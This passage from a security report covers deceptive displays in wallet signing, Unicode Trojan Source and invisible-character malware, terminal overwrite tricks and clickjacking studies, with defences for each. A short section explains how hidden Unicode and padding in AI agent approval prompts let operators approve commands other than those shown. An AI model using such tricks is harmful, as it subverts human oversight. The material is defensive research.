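*ERC-7730*, a draft standard by Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), puts the missing information in a JSON file called a descriptor. It covers both transactions and EIP-712 messages. Because the file is separate from the contract, developers can describe contracts already in use without changing them.

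Each file has three parts. The context lists the contracts the file applies to, the metadata gives facts such as a token's name and decimals, and the display section says how to label and format each function's inputs. A wallet uses the file for the approval above as follows:

1. It checks that the blockchain and the token contract's address match the context.
2. It removes the input names from each function listed in the file, hashes the result, and looks for one whose first four bytes are `095ea7b3`.
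3. It splits the data into an address and a number, using the types in that function.
4. It replaces the address with a trusted name if it has one, and converts the number with the token's decimals.
5. It displays the action and the labelled fields, or a single sentence containing the same values.

The first check is essential because a function with a familiar selector can do something else, as the Bybit attackers' `transfer` did. The file for USDT must therefore apply only to the real USDT contract.

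Ledger's *Clear-signing* (2022) shows a token swap as raw bytes, then as decoded fields, and finally as a sentence about swapping 5,830 USDC, another dollar-backed token, for 5.3 ether. The sentence is easier to check. But the raw bytes in the article are from a different swap, with a different token contract and an amount of 11,300,000, or 11.3 units at six decimals. This is probably an editing mistake, and few readers would notice it without decoding the bytes, which supports Ledger's case for clear signing.

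### Who writes the files and who vouches for them

A contract's developers are best placed to write its description file, since they know what each function is for. *Implement ERC-7730*, a guide on the Clear Signing initiative's website, explains how they submit the file to a public registry on GitHub. Software checks the file's format and whether it matches the deployed contract, and maintainers then review the wording. Ledger lists misleading or incomplete labels among the usual reasons for rejection. Software can confirm that a function takes an address and an amount, but someone has to read the contract's code to know whether "Deposit" accurately describes what the function does.

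A second proposed standard, ERC-8176, lets auditors and other reviewers sign a statement, called an attestation, that a file describes its contract faithfully. As Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* explains, each wallet chooses whose attestations to accept. For example, a wallet could use only files attested by Ledger and the auditing company Cyfrin. The attestation also lets the wallet detect a file altered in transit. Reviewers can revoke attestations on the blockchain, but an offline device can't detect a revocation by itself.

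Ledger started the standard and handed stewardship to the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, in May 2026. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) describes the foundation as a "credibly neutral steward" of the registry. Clear Signing's *Governance* rules out a central trust authority and leaves the final decision about each file to the wallet. The registry's design allows malicious files, so a listing is not evidence that a file is accurate.

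This arrangement suits competing wallet makers, who would be reluctant to depend on a directory run by Ledger. But the wallet maker decides whom to trust on the owner's behalf, and another wallet may describe the same transaction differently. Reviewers also have little financial reason to attest to files. Four Pillars notes that the Ethereum Foundation's million-dollar audit programme pays for audits of protocols, not for reviews of their description files.

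In *EIP-7730*, the forum discussion of the standard, one critic objected that a format is only half a solution unless wallets have a trustworthy way to get the files, and called central registries "honeypots" for attackers. *ERC-8283* proposes a blockchain registry that anyone can write to, with wallets relying on attestations. This would remove the maintainers as a bottleneck, but wallets would still need competent reviewers.

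### Coverage and wallet support in 2026

According to Four Pillars, the registry had 346 description files from 44 protocols on 7 May 2026. That is very few compared with the millions of contracts that Sourcify hopes to cover. But the 44 include Uniswap, Aave, Tether, Circle and Safe, which many people use, so the registry probably covers a much larger share of transactions than of contracts. These counts don't measure how often a typical owner still has to sign blind.

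The standard is still a draft. The current file format is version 2.1, and Castillo and colleagues are preparing version 3. Sourcify lists working implementations by Ledger, Trezor and Ambire, along with libraries for other wallet developers. MetaMask and WalletConnect contribute to the project, but in May Four Pillars considered the timelines for software wallets uncertain. Some hardware wallets may not support the format's more advanced features.

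Even a device that supports clear signing may not show a readable screen for every covered contract. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* says that a Ledger device shows a transaction from another company's wallet in readable form only if that company has an agreement with Ledger. This significantly restricts a standard that Ledger describes as open and permissionless.

Foundation, a hardware wallet company, has released a test version of an Ethereum signing app with a grant from the Ethereum Foundation, a separate organization. The app displays a transaction's digest so the owner can compare it with one computed on a second machine.

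Most claims about how well clear signing works come from the people building it. Sourcify's estimate that ERC-7730 can solve "maybe 99% of cases" is a contributor's guess. Cyfrin, which published the first attestations, also contributes to the project. Trail of Bits sells audits rather than wallets, so its support for the standard carries more weight than Ledger's. But its argument is about the design, and the phishing figures measure losses without showing how many a readable screen would have prevented.

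### How a readable description can be wrong

An owner who reads a description must trust whoever supplied it. The format lets a file hide a field, which is useful for technical values that nobody needs to see. A thief could label a function "Claim reward" and use the same option to hide the spender. Honest authors can also make mistakes. One example in the draft standard gives the token DAI six decimals, but the real contract uses 18. A wallet that used this value would display one DAI as a trillion.

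Some of the displayed information comes from outside the file. Castillo and colleagues describe a worthless token whose contract returns "USDT" as its name, so a wallet might show it as the real USDT. They want wallets to keep lists of well-known tokens and warn about unknown ones.

Upgrading a contract can make a correct description false. Many contracts are proxies, which run replaceable code from a second contract, as Bybit's wallet did. If the developers replace that code but keep the function names and inputs, the selector still matches and the wallet displays the old description. The draft recommends tying the file for an upgradeable contract to the proxy's address and updating it after major changes, whereas Sourcify says the specification attaches files to the code behind the proxy. The second approach is safer in one respect, because new code would have no description until somebody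 wrote one. But the wallet must then look up which code the proxy currently uses, which an offline device can't do by itself.

A transaction can also contain another call in one of its fields. The wallet then needs a second file to describe the inner call. If it can't find one, or doesn't support nested calls, the draft lets it display a digest of the inner call instead. Four Pillars suggests that a description file could have made the Bybit signers' devices show that the contract's logic was being replaced. But nobody would have written an accurate file for the attackers' contract, so the devices could at best have warned of a delegatecall to an unknown contract.

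Even an honest developer can't describe every function in this format. One participant in the *EIP-7730* discussion gave the example of a contract that makes several payments, only some of which the signer funds. Showing every amount would overstate what she pays, while showing only the first could leave out most of it. The participant wanted a rule that selects the payments she funds. Sourcify explains that the format deliberately isn't a full programming language, because wallets have to stay simple.

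Ledger says its devices fall back to blind signing for EIP-712 messages if no file matches. If the device gets its files through the laptop, malware there can trigger this fallback by withholding the file, even though it can't alter an attested file unnoticed. A device that normally shows a description for a contract should therefore refuse to sign blind for that contract, or at least give a prominent warning.

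Revocation has a similar problem. If reviewers withdraw their attestations because thieves have taken over a contract, a wallet that only discards the file will treat the contract like any other unknown contract. A participant in the discussion proposed a separate "removed - malicious" state with its own warning. The warning would be a clear improvement as long as owners routinely sign blind.

### Predicting the effects with simulation

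A simulator runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current data and reports what would change. It follows nested calls and needs no description file, so it can help with unknown contracts. The token approval changes an allowance but no balances, so the simulator has to report allowances too. Ledger argues that a legitimate transfer to another blockchain can look like a total loss, because the simulator shows the tokens leaving one chain but not arriving on the other.

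The simulation's prediction holds only if the data it used stays the same until the transaction runs. Suppose a contract offers a bonus to anyone who sends it 10 ether. While a stored setting is on, the contract immediately returns 10.1 ether, so the simulation shows a gain of 0.1 ether. The contract's author then turns the setting off before the wallet owner's transaction runs. The contract keeps her 10 ether, even though she signed exactly the bytes that the simulator tested.

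Scam Sniffer reported a theft of this kind in January 2025, in which the victim lost about 143 ether, then worth some 460,000 dollars. A phishing site invited the victim to claim a payout, and the simulation showed a small amount of ether coming in. The thieves changed the contract's data after the simulation, and the victim signed about 30 seconds later. Running the simulation again just before signing would leave less time for such a change, but the data could still change before the transaction runs.

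In the invented bonus example, decoding the transaction would show the owner sending 10 ether to an unknown contract, which is true whatever the setting. Decoding describes the instructions she signs, and simulation estimates their result. A wallet should ideally show both, along with any limits the contract enforces when it runs. For example, a swap for "at least 0.42 WETH" (a tokenized form of ether) fails if the exchange can't deliver that much.

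The simulator must also receive the same bytes as the signing device. According to Four Pillars, Radiant's developers had run their transactions through Tenderly, a simulator, before the theft, and it showed nothing wrong.

### Addresses that resemble a familiar one

A wallet can decode a transaction perfectly and still show its owner an address she mistakes for another. In a fraud called address poisoning, thieves generate an address with the same first and last digits as one she has paid before. They then send her a tiny or worthless payment, or fake a transfer record, so that their address appears in her transaction history. If she copies that address for her next payment, her wallet will accurately display the thieves' address.

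Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues searched two years of records from Ethereum and a similar blockchain, BNB Smart Chain, and found about 270 million such attempts against 17 million victims. They identified 6,633 that succeeded, causing losses of at least 83.8 million dollars. Only about one attempt in 41,000 worked, but attempts are cheap and a victim can lose a lot of money through a single mistake.

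An address book prevents this if the owner checked the address when she saved it and malware can't change the entry. A hardware wallet should therefore store the entry on the device, or verify a signature that covers both the name and the address.

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets people register names such as `vitalik.eth` and link them to addresses. Names are easier to recognize than addresses, but whoever controls a name can link it to a new address, and a compromised lookup service can return the wrong one. Castillo and colleagues therefore want wallets to show the full address beside the name and indicate where the name came from. However, their draft lets each device determine how much of a raw address to cut off. Wallets that show only the first and last few digits hide the middle ones, where a lookalike address differs from the real one.

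Ethereum addresses also have a checksum, encoded in the pattern of capital letters, which catches most typing errors. It doesn't catch lookalike addresses, because the thieves' address has a valid checksum too.

Software can compare all 40 digits reliably, and could warn the owner when a new address has the same beginning and end as a saved one. If she has to compare the addresses herself and won't read every digit, she should check a few from the middle. Checking four middle digits would miss about one in 65,536 lookalikes that match only at the ends. For a first payment, she has no saved address to compare with, so she should confirm the new one through a separate channel, such as by phoning the recipient on a number she already has.

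## Characters that make displayed code differ from the code that runs

A person reading source code or a shell command on a screen can't always tell from the displayed shapes which stored characters the computer will act on. Doctored fonts cause the same problem in signed documents. It can happen even though code and commands are already text, unlike a wallet transaction, which has to be decoded before the wallet's owner can read it.

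Unicode, the standard for nearly all modern text, assigns each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter а, which looks identical in most fonts, is U+0430. To display a line, a program converts the stored bytes into code points, applies any that control the layout, and draws a glyph (a shape from a font) for each of the others. Shells and compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run, process the code points and don't use the glyphs.

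Unlike the altered PDFs, which needed an addition after signing, this code does not have to change after approval. The reviewer and the compiler get the same bytes, so the digests match.

### Characters that reverse the reading direction

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but numbers and English words inside them run from left to right. Programs use Unicode's bidirectional algorithm to work out the display order, and writers can correct its mistakes with invisible direction characters. For example, after a right-to-left override, the stored letters `abc` appear as `cba`. Other direction characters, called isolates, can move whole blocks of text.

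*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that text-direction characters can make one valid program look like another. A compiler normally rejects stray control characters, but it ignores comments (notes for human readers) and accepts almost anything in a string (quoted text). Direction characters in those places can still move the neighbouring code on the screen. In one Python example, a program appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. The word `return` looks like part of a comment but is an instruction, so the function stops early and the balance stays at 100. In a C example, a check for administrator rights looks like code but is inside a comment, so the program never performs it.

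The attack worked in all 12 languages tested: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Only the compiler for Solidity, a language for Ethereum contracts, had any defence, and it rejected overrides but not isolates.

Boucher and Anderson also opened their examples in ten code editors and on three code-hosting sites, using Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and Atom displayed the false version on all three systems, as did GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab in Chrome and Firefox. IntelliJ showed the hidden characters, Sublime Text didn't apply them, and Eclipse garbled the line on Windows but displayed the false version on macOS and Ubuntu. A careful reviewer's chance of noticing the attack therefore depended largely on which editor she used.

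### How compilers, editors and code hosts responded

Boucher and Anderson began contacting 19 organizations in July 2021 and held back publication for 99 days. Nine organizations committed to a patch. The Rust compiler now rejects direction characters unless the programmer writes them as visible codes, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, warns about their misuse by default. The rival LLVM project put its check in a separate tool to keep its compiler fast. The Java team considered the attack a problem for code editors to solve. VS Code, Bitbucket, GitLab and GitHub now make direction characters visible, and GitHub also shows the banner it announced in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*.

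The Java team has a point, because compilers process a lot of code that no person will read. But developers also read code in emails and terminal windows, which show it as plain text without recognizing comments or strings. A compiler check works whatever screen the reviewer used, so Boucher and Anderson's preference for compiler defences seems right.

Checking for unclosed direction characters would raise few false alarms in most projects. GitHub searched more than a billion commits (saved changes to code) from 2021 for these characters and found 7,444 results. Boucher and Anderson classed 98.8% of the results as false positives, which is fewer than one false alarm per 130,000 commits. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript and experiments by people who had received the embargoed report.

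The Unicode Consortium formed a working group that revised Unicode's core specifications in 2022 and then wrote a standard for source code (Unicode Consortium, 2023). *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Unicode Consortium, 2024) recommends that editors divide each line into its syntactic parts and determine the display order of the characters in each part separately, so that a direction character inside a comment can't change where the code outside the comment appears.

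### Characters that draw nothing

Some characters are invisible on screen. If one of two identical-looking strings contains a zero-width space, a program that compares them will find them unequal. Boucher and Anderson also tried putting an invisible character in a function's name so that it would look the same as another function's, but nearly every compiler rejected the name.

A line break can cause similar trouble if the editor recognizes it and the compiler doesn't. In a C example from the Unicode Consortium, a safety check appears on its own line below a comment. The compiler treats both lines as one comment, so it skips the check.

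In 2025, criminals used invisible characters to hide malicious code in published software. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, which normally choose a variant of the symbol before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte value, and a run of selectors can store any data. A short piece of visible code can then turn that data back into a program.

One case was os-info-checker-es6, a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. *JavaSith* (2025) describes a scanner for such packages and tests it on an imitation of os-info-checker-es6 that used zero-width spaces. The scanner flagged the unusual characters, which are easy for software to find.

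GlassWorm, which the security company Koi Security reported that October, spread through VS Code extensions. Koi told SecurityWeek that the worm's hidden code looked like blank lines or spaces to a reviewer. The worm stole npm and GitHub login details and targeted 49 cryptocurrency wallet extensions. Truesec's *GlassWorm* counts seven compromised extensions on the Open VSX marketplace on 17 October, with 35,800 total downloads, while iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* gives 10,700 downloads for seven extensions. Neither figure measures how many computers the worm infected. In November the worm returned in three more extensions with over 10,000 downloads, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025).

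Techzine reported Koi's claim that GlassWorm was the first attack of its kind to use invisible characters. The npm package used them earlier, so the claim can only be true of worms.

Endor Labs found that the warnings added after Trojan Source hadn't solved this problem, since variation selectors remained largely invisible in editors. The Unicode Consortium had already noted that VS Code outlines any symbol with a variation selector. But the outline surrounds the symbol and everything attached to it, so one selector and several thousand could look the same without a count.

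In May, GitHub (2025) added a warning for hidden text, noting that such text can be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI". The warning appears on GitHub's site, so it doesn't help someone who installs an extension from a marketplace.

### Letters that look alike

Reading every character exposes a lookalike wallet address, but a reader can't see when a Cyrillic letter replaces an identical Latin one. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a C program that appears to set every number in a table to zero. It clears only the diagonal, because one loop counter is a Cyrillic і and the other is a Latin i. Boucher and Anderson defined two different functions that both appeared to be named `sayHello`, and this worked in ten of the 12 languages they tried. GCC rejected the code, and the Rust compiler warned about the mixed alphabets.

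Human reviewers failed a similar test at curl, a widely used data transfer tool. *Detecting malicious Unicode*, by curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg, describes how contributor James Fuller submitted a large cleanup in which he had replaced one letter of a web address with a Unicode lookalike. No reviewer or automated check noticed. GitHub's comparison view can mark such a line as changed, but the old and new letters look the same. The project then added an automated check, according to heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co*. According to an update to Stenberg's article, GitHub told him it was treating the matter as a security issue and working on a fix.

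### Terminal control sequences

A terminal, the text window in which developers run commands, treats some characters as instructions. A carriage return moves the cursor to the start of the line, and sequences that begin with the escape character can change colours, move the cursor or erase text. Programs use these characters to draw progress bars, for example. But if a program prints untrusted text without filtering it, that text can overwrite part of itself on the screen.

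Suppose a program prints this line, with an invented `pay` command and ␍ standing for a carriage return:

```
pay 2480 to 90817264␍pay 480 to 20415533 
```

The terminal prints the first payment, returns to the start of the line, and prints the second payment over it. The final space covers the last digit of the thief's account number. The customer sees only 480 euros going to the plumber, but a program that receives the stored text gets both payments. The file viewer `less` shows most control characters as visible codes, while `cat` sends them to the terminal unchanged.

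### Why approval prompts have the same problem

An approval prompt can mislead a person even when the agent's runtime copies the command exactly from the tool call, because the person sees glyphs while the shell receives code points. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) notes that an operator can approve a command other than the one displayed. The operator also has less protection than a code reviewer, because the command may run within seconds, before a colleague or test can catch the mistake.

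In October 2026, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the Python software for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, passed blank characters and a right-to-left override to the client unchanged.

Long blank padding can also push the harmful end of a command off the screen and leave only a harmless beginning in view. The padding can consist of ordinary spaces and line breaks, so a filter for unusual characters isn't enough.

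### A procedure for displaying untrusted text

A list of forbidden characters is hard to complete, as Solidity's partial defence showed. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters that Unicode classes as control or format characters. It selected 130 as invisible, but notes that the result can change with the program and the surrounding text. The 235 characters don't include the variation selectors GlassWorm used, because Unicode classes those as marks. They also omit the blank Braille cell, which is classed as a symbol, and the Hangul filler, a blank character classed as a letter.

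A list of permitted characters is therefore safer. For a shell command, a prompt could work like this:

1. Put the value in quotation marks, with a backslash before any quotation mark or backslash inside it, so that the person can see where it begins and ends.
2. Print the 95 printable ASCII characters as they are.
3. Replace every other character with its code in double brackets, and give a count for repeated characters. Do the same for more than three spaces in a row. The double brackets aren't ASCII characters, so the value can't imitate them.
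4. Name any direction characters without applying them, and put a warning above the value.
5. If the value is too long for the screen, show its beginning and end, state how many characters are missing in between, and let the person open the full text.

A harmless test string can combine several of the tricks. It consists of `echo p`, a Cyrillic а, `id`, 300 blank Braille cells, a right-to-left override, `084`, and the character that ends the override. The `echo` command only prints text. An ordinary window shows `echo paid`, a long blank stretch and then, possibly off the screen, `480`. The procedure shows this instead:

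```
Warning: text direction changes; 303 of 314 characters are not plain ASCII
"echo p⟦U+0430⟧id⟦U+2800 ×300⟧⟦U+202E right-to-left⟧084⟦U+202C end⟧"
```

The earlier payment line becomes `"pay 2480 to 90817264⟦U+000D⟧pay 480 to 20415533 "`, which shows both payments. Few people know what U+0430 means, so the prompt should also say in words that it is a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin a.

Kodathala and colleagues use similar rules in their approval card, which also shortens long values and lets the user expand them. They found that the agent software OpenClaw already escapes invisible characters and limits the length.

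If the runtime removes characters from the text before displaying it, it has to run the cleaned version. If it ran the original, the person would again have approved something other than what runs. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned text, raising an alert if they differ, and logging what the software removed.

### The cost for Arabic, Hebrew and other scripts

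Printing only ASCII is reasonable for most command names and account numbers. But if an agent asks to send an email in Arabic, the same rule turns the whole message into codes the person can't check. Some languages also need invisible characters for correct spelling. The Persian word for "update" contains a zero-width non-joiner, and without it the letters spell the name Behrooz.

The Unicode Consortium therefore opposes banning direction characters. Boucher and Anderson think a ban in source code would be enough in most settings, but they prefer to reject only unclosed direction characters. That seems a good compromise for messages too, if the prompt also isolates each value so it can't reorder the text around it.

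An approval prompt that marks direction characters in an email should also apply them, because the recipient's software will apply them and the sender needs to see the same result. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an Arabic sentence stating that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. If an editor shows the direction characters as symbols but drops their effect, the sentence appears to state the reverse. For a shell command, the stored order matters instead, because the shell follows it.

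Lookalike warnings also need different rules, because highlighting every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would cover a Russian message in warnings, and its readers would soon turn them off. The Consortium recommends flagging words that mix alphabets deceptively and names that look the same as another name in the program. The second check is needed because a word written entirely in Cyrillic, such as ехр, can look exactly like the Latin exp. An email prompt could similarly compare a new address with the sender's saved contacts.

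The prompt can apply the right rule only if the runtime marks each value as a command, an address or a message. If the runtime passes one undivided block of text, the safe choice is to show every non-ASCII character as a code, which makes the prompt least useful to people who write in Arabic, Hebrew or Persian.

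## Making sure the click or tap was meant for the confirmation

Even if a dialog shows every character correctly, a person can press its button while believing she is pressing something else. If the dialog is for a bank payment, the bank then receives a genuine click approving a payment she never considered. Security researchers call this trick clickjacking on the web and tapjacking on a touchscreen.

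An attacker can misdirect a click without malware on the user's laptop. A web page can display another site's page in a frame, set the frame's transparency, and place other content on top of it. The browser delivers a click to the framed page even if the user can't see it. On a phone, one app can draw over another.

### Hidden, partly covered or badly timed

Suppose a customer is logged in to her bank and opens a thief's page that offers a free game. The page contains a frame that loads the bank's dialog for a payment to the thief.

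The thief can make the dialog transparent and place it over the game's "Play" button, so that she sees "Play" but presses "Confirm". He can also leave the dialog visible and hide her mouse pointer. His page draws a false pointer some distance from the real one, and as she steers the false pointer to "Play", the real one moves onto "Confirm".

The attacker can also cover only part of the dialog. If his page puts the words "Claim your voucher" over the payee and the amount, the user can see the "Confirm" button and means to press it, but she thinks she is claiming a voucher when she is approving a payment.

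Finally, the attacker can show the whole dialog but control when it appears. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen. If the dialog appears just before the user taps, she confirms the payment before she notices it.

### How often people fall for it

In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues measured the success of such tricks in February 2012. They recruited 3,521 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for a one-minute task that paid 25 cents and used harmless copies of the buttons. They randomly assigned each person one of 27 combinations of attack and defence. After they excluded repeat participants and, where a test needed a Facebook login, anyone they couldn't confirm was logged in, 2,064 people remained.

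In the first attack, a loud video advertisement played beside a "skip this ad" link. The page showed a false pointer, and anyone who used it to click the link pressed "Allow" in a webcam dialog instead. The attack worked on 31 of 72 people. In a control group without the trick, 4 of 68 pressed "Allow". Only about half of the control group tried to skip the advertisement. If the same share of the attacked group tried, the attack worked on about 84% of those who did.

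In the second attack, people were asked to double-click. After the first click, a Google window requesting access to the person's account data opened under the pointer, so that the second click would land on its "Allow" button. This worked on 43 of 90 people. Many of the others probably escaped because the window opened too slowly. It took more than half a second to appear for 31 of the 46 people who ran out of time.

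The third attack, a fast game of clicking on buttons with a $100 prize, had the highest success rate but is the weakest evidence about clickjacking. When a Facebook "Like" button appeared under a false pointer, 83 of 84 people pressed it. But 83 of 84 also pressed it in a version without any trick, where the button appeared as the next target. Huang and colleagues found from the logs that many people had noticed the button, hovered over it for several seconds and then clicked anyway. They therefore preferred to count only people who clicked the first time their pointer reached the button. By that count, the attack with the false pointer still succeeded on 78 of 84 people.

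### Forbidding frames

A web designer's first defence is a line in the site's response that tells the browser not to display the page inside another site's page. The older form is called X-Frame-Options and the newer one frame-ancestors. Either prevents another site from framing a dialog and then hiding, cropping or covering it. *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (Lekies and colleagues, 2012) found that about 15% of the sites analysed protected themselves against clickjacking. That figure is too old to describe the web today, but a missing instruction is still easy to overlook, and a bank should send it with every page where a customer can approve something.

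A ban on frames breaks anything that other sites are supposed to embed, such as a "Like" button, a checkout dialog or the page where a card issuer asks an online shopper to approve a payment. The site can instead list the pages allowed to frame it. This works well for a company with ten partners, but Facebook would have to list much of the web for its "Like" button.

The ban on framing also doesn't stop attacks that rely on timing. In the double-click experiment, Google's window could not be framed, so the attacking page opened it as a separate window. In December 2024 the security researcher Paulos Yibelo described the same kind of attack under the name DoubleClickjacking, and it still worked against large sites.

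### Refusing touches while something covers the dialog

A dialog can also check whether it is visible when the click arrives. Android did this early, and its experience shows that the protection depends heavily on exactly what the check covers.

Android apps can ask for permission to draw over other apps, for example to show floating chat bubbles. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) found that 454 of 4,455 top apps on Google Play (10.2%) requested this permission, and that Android granted it automatically to apps installed from the store. As a safeguard, Android marked each tap that had passed through another app's window before reaching a button, so that the button's app could reject it.

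But the mark showed only whether something covered the spot the finger touched. A malicious app could cover the whole screen except for a hole over the "OK" button, and a tap through the hole would arrive unmarked. Fratantonio and colleagues point out that even checking that the whole button was visible would not have helped, because a person who sees only "OK" can't know what she is authorizing.

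The app also had to detect when to show the next step. Android reported taps outside the app's own windows without giving their position. The hole was the only place outside those windows, so a report without a position meant the person had tapped the hole. Three taps on a fake tutorial were enough to switch on the accessibility permission. The app could then press buttons by itself, and it installed a second app with every permission while the person watched a video.

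The researchers tried this on 20 people from their own institution, once with the attack and once without. Nobody suspected anything. Even after the researchers told them the app was malicious and let them examine the phone, they couldn't work out what it had done. The sample is small, but these people had a run without the attack to compare with, which a victim at home wouldn't have.

In 2017 Google had no comprehensive fix. Android 10 later addressed this hole by marking taps on a window that is partly covered somewhere other than where the user tapped. Since Android 12, the system also blocks most taps that pass through another app's opaque window, and an app can ask it to hide other apps' overlays. Hiding them is the best of these measures for an approval screen, because it protects the payee and the amount as well as the button. These measures can inconvenience people who use overlays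 legitimately. Their chat bubbles vanish, or a button stops responding because of a screen-dimming app, with no visible reason. Checks for overlays also don't reliably stop taps that software generates. In the 2017 tests, Android didn't mark taps made by an accessibility service.

Huang and colleagues proposed a similar check for the web, called InContext. When someone clicks on a sensitive element, the browser takes a screenshot of that area, draws the element by itself on a blank surface, and discards the click if the two pictures differ. Their prototype for Internet Explorer 9 added at most about 30 milliseconds per click. An earlier Firefox extension, NoScript, made the same comparison for every frame from another site and raised false alarms, so InContext checks only elements that a site has marked as sensitive. Sites can't use transparency, zooming or rotation on those elements.

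InContext did not become a standard part of browsers. The W3C based a draft specification on it, but researchers then got past the draft's protections with five attacks that exploit human perception and succeeded 20% to 99% of the time. Chrome does let a site check whether an embedded element is uncovered and undistorted, which is useful for a payment button that other sites have to embed.

### Animations that hide a screen without covering it

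*TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets around Android's checks. An Android app can open another app's screen or a system permission prompt and choose the animation it opens with. The malicious app chooses one that leaves the new screen almost completely transparent for a few seconds. The person still sees the old screen, but her taps go to the new one in front of it. Nothing covers the new screen, so a check for overlays doesn't detect the attack, and the malicious app needs no permissions.

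The researchers disguised the attack as a game of tapping bugs. They could place each bug over the spot they wanted the player to press, according to TU Wien Informatics, the department where most of them work. All 20 people they tested missed at least one variant of the attack. This result is weaker than the one for Cloak and Dagger, since someone who missed one variant may have noticed another. Still, one unnoticed tap may be enough for an attacker, because it could grant camera access or wipe the phone.

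Of 99,705 Play Store apps, 76.3% were vulnerable to the trick, but Beer and colleagues found none that used it. An app is vulnerable if one of its screens accepts taps before the opening animation ends, and another app can choose that animation and open the screen within the other app's own sequence of screens. A developer can therefore fix an approval screen without waiting for a change to Android, either by switching off animations chosen by other apps on that screen or by ignoring taps until it has fully appeared. The result is a moment's delay or a less smooth transition.

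The attack worked on Android 15. Chrome and Firefox have fixed a version of it that affected websites. Google said in July 2025 that it would address the problem in Android in a future update, so a phone that has had no updates since then remains exposed. Its owner can guard against the attack by switching off animations in the accessibility settings.

### Requiring a minimum time on the screen

A visibility check detects a hidden or covered dialog, but not one that appears in full just before the click. The usual defence is to ignore clicks until the dialog has been visible and still for some time. In the double-click experiment, the attack worked on 43 of 90 people with no delay, 2 of 91 with a delay of 250 milliseconds, and 1 of 89 with a delay of 500 milliseconds.

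Huang and colleagues also tried a rule without a timer. If a dialog appears under the pointer, it ignores every click until the person has moved the pointer out and back in. None of 88 people fell for the attack under this rule. The difference from the results with delays was not statistically significant, but the rule also works against an attacker who gets the person to wait out a fixed delay, for example by asking her to hold the mouse still, close her eyes and click after five seconds.

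The fast game was much harder to defend against. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew about the half-second delay and would show the "Like" button half a second before he expected the click. They combined the delay with the pointer rule and froze everything around the button when the pointer came near, which exposed the false pointer. The table counts people who clicked the first time their pointer reached the button.

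| Defence in the fast game | People caught |
|---|---|
| None | 78 of 84 |
| Delay, pointer rule and freezing, with no margin around the button | 42 of 77 |
| The same, with a margin of 10 pixels | 27 of 78 |
| The same, with a margin of 20 pixels | 12 of 73 |
| The same, plus half a second's wait each time the pointer enters the button | 3 of 73 |

Blank space around a "Confirm" button is therefore easy to add and surprisingly effective. But even with the strongest combination in the table, 45 of 73 people eventually pressed the button, most of them after hesitating over it. A timing defence can't stop someone who has seen the button and presses it to get on with the game.

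Delays annoy people, who take an unresponsive button for a broken one. Greying out the button until it works can reduce this annoyance. The pointer rule doesn't transfer to touchscreens, because a finger has no position until it touches the glass. Phones therefore have to rely on a delay, such as the one-second minimum in Android's Protected Confirmation. The timer should restart whenever the dialog moves, changes or becomes visible again. Half a second is long enough to notice a dialog but not to read an account number, so the delay prevents accidental answers but does little to prevent careless ones.

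### Moving the question off the page

Many password managers display their confirmation inside a web page that an attacker may control. These password managers run as browser extensions. When someone visits a page with a form, the extension inserts a small menu into the page that offers to fill in a saved login, card or address. By choosing an entry, the person approves giving that data to the page. But a script on the page can alter the menu, just as it can alter any other part of the page.

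The independent researcher Marek Tóth presented the consequences at the DEF CON security conference in August 2025. A malicious page makes the password manager's menu invisible but still clickable, then places it under a cookie notice or something else that people click without thinking. A ban on frames doesn't prevent this because the menu isn't in a frame. According to Tóth, one click anywhere on such a page could give away card details, personal data or logins (The Hacker News, 2025). Logins are normally harder to steal than card details because a password manager offers them only on the site they belong to, so the attacker has to get a script onto that site. All 11 password managers Tóth tested, with roughly 40 million active installations between them, were vulnerable in some form.

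1Password and LastPass first classed his reports as only "informative", according to The Hacker News. 1Password (2025) then added an "Ask before filling" alert in version 8.11.7.2, but said there is "no comprehensive technical fix". It still lists a type of saved item as affected if the user hasn't turned on the alert for it. CERT Coordination Center's October advisory, *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025), listed seven suppliers it had notified. It had no statement from any of them and listed the status of each as unknown, so they may or may not have fixed their products.

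The CERT Coordination Center concludes that suppliers, web developers and users share the responsibility and that none of them can remove the vulnerability alone. That is true as long as the menu is part of the page. But a supplier could reduce the risk considerably on its own by asking for confirmation in the extension's own window, which opens from the browser's toolbar and can't be restyled by a page. An alert inserted into the page would have the same weakness as the menu.

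A separate window requires an extra click and takes the user away from the form she was filling in. It can still open just as she is about to click, so it also needs a delay before it accepts input. Windows' secure desktop and a device with its own screen separate the confirmation further but interrupt her more. A browser window seems a reasonable compromise for a card number, but stronger separation is worth the interruption for a payment that nobody can reverse.

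### Prompts that name the wrong app

A person can see a prompt clearly and answer it deliberately, and still be wrong about where the request came from. When a Mac app requests access to the microphone or calendar, macOS shows a prompt with the app's name, and most people decide largely on that name.

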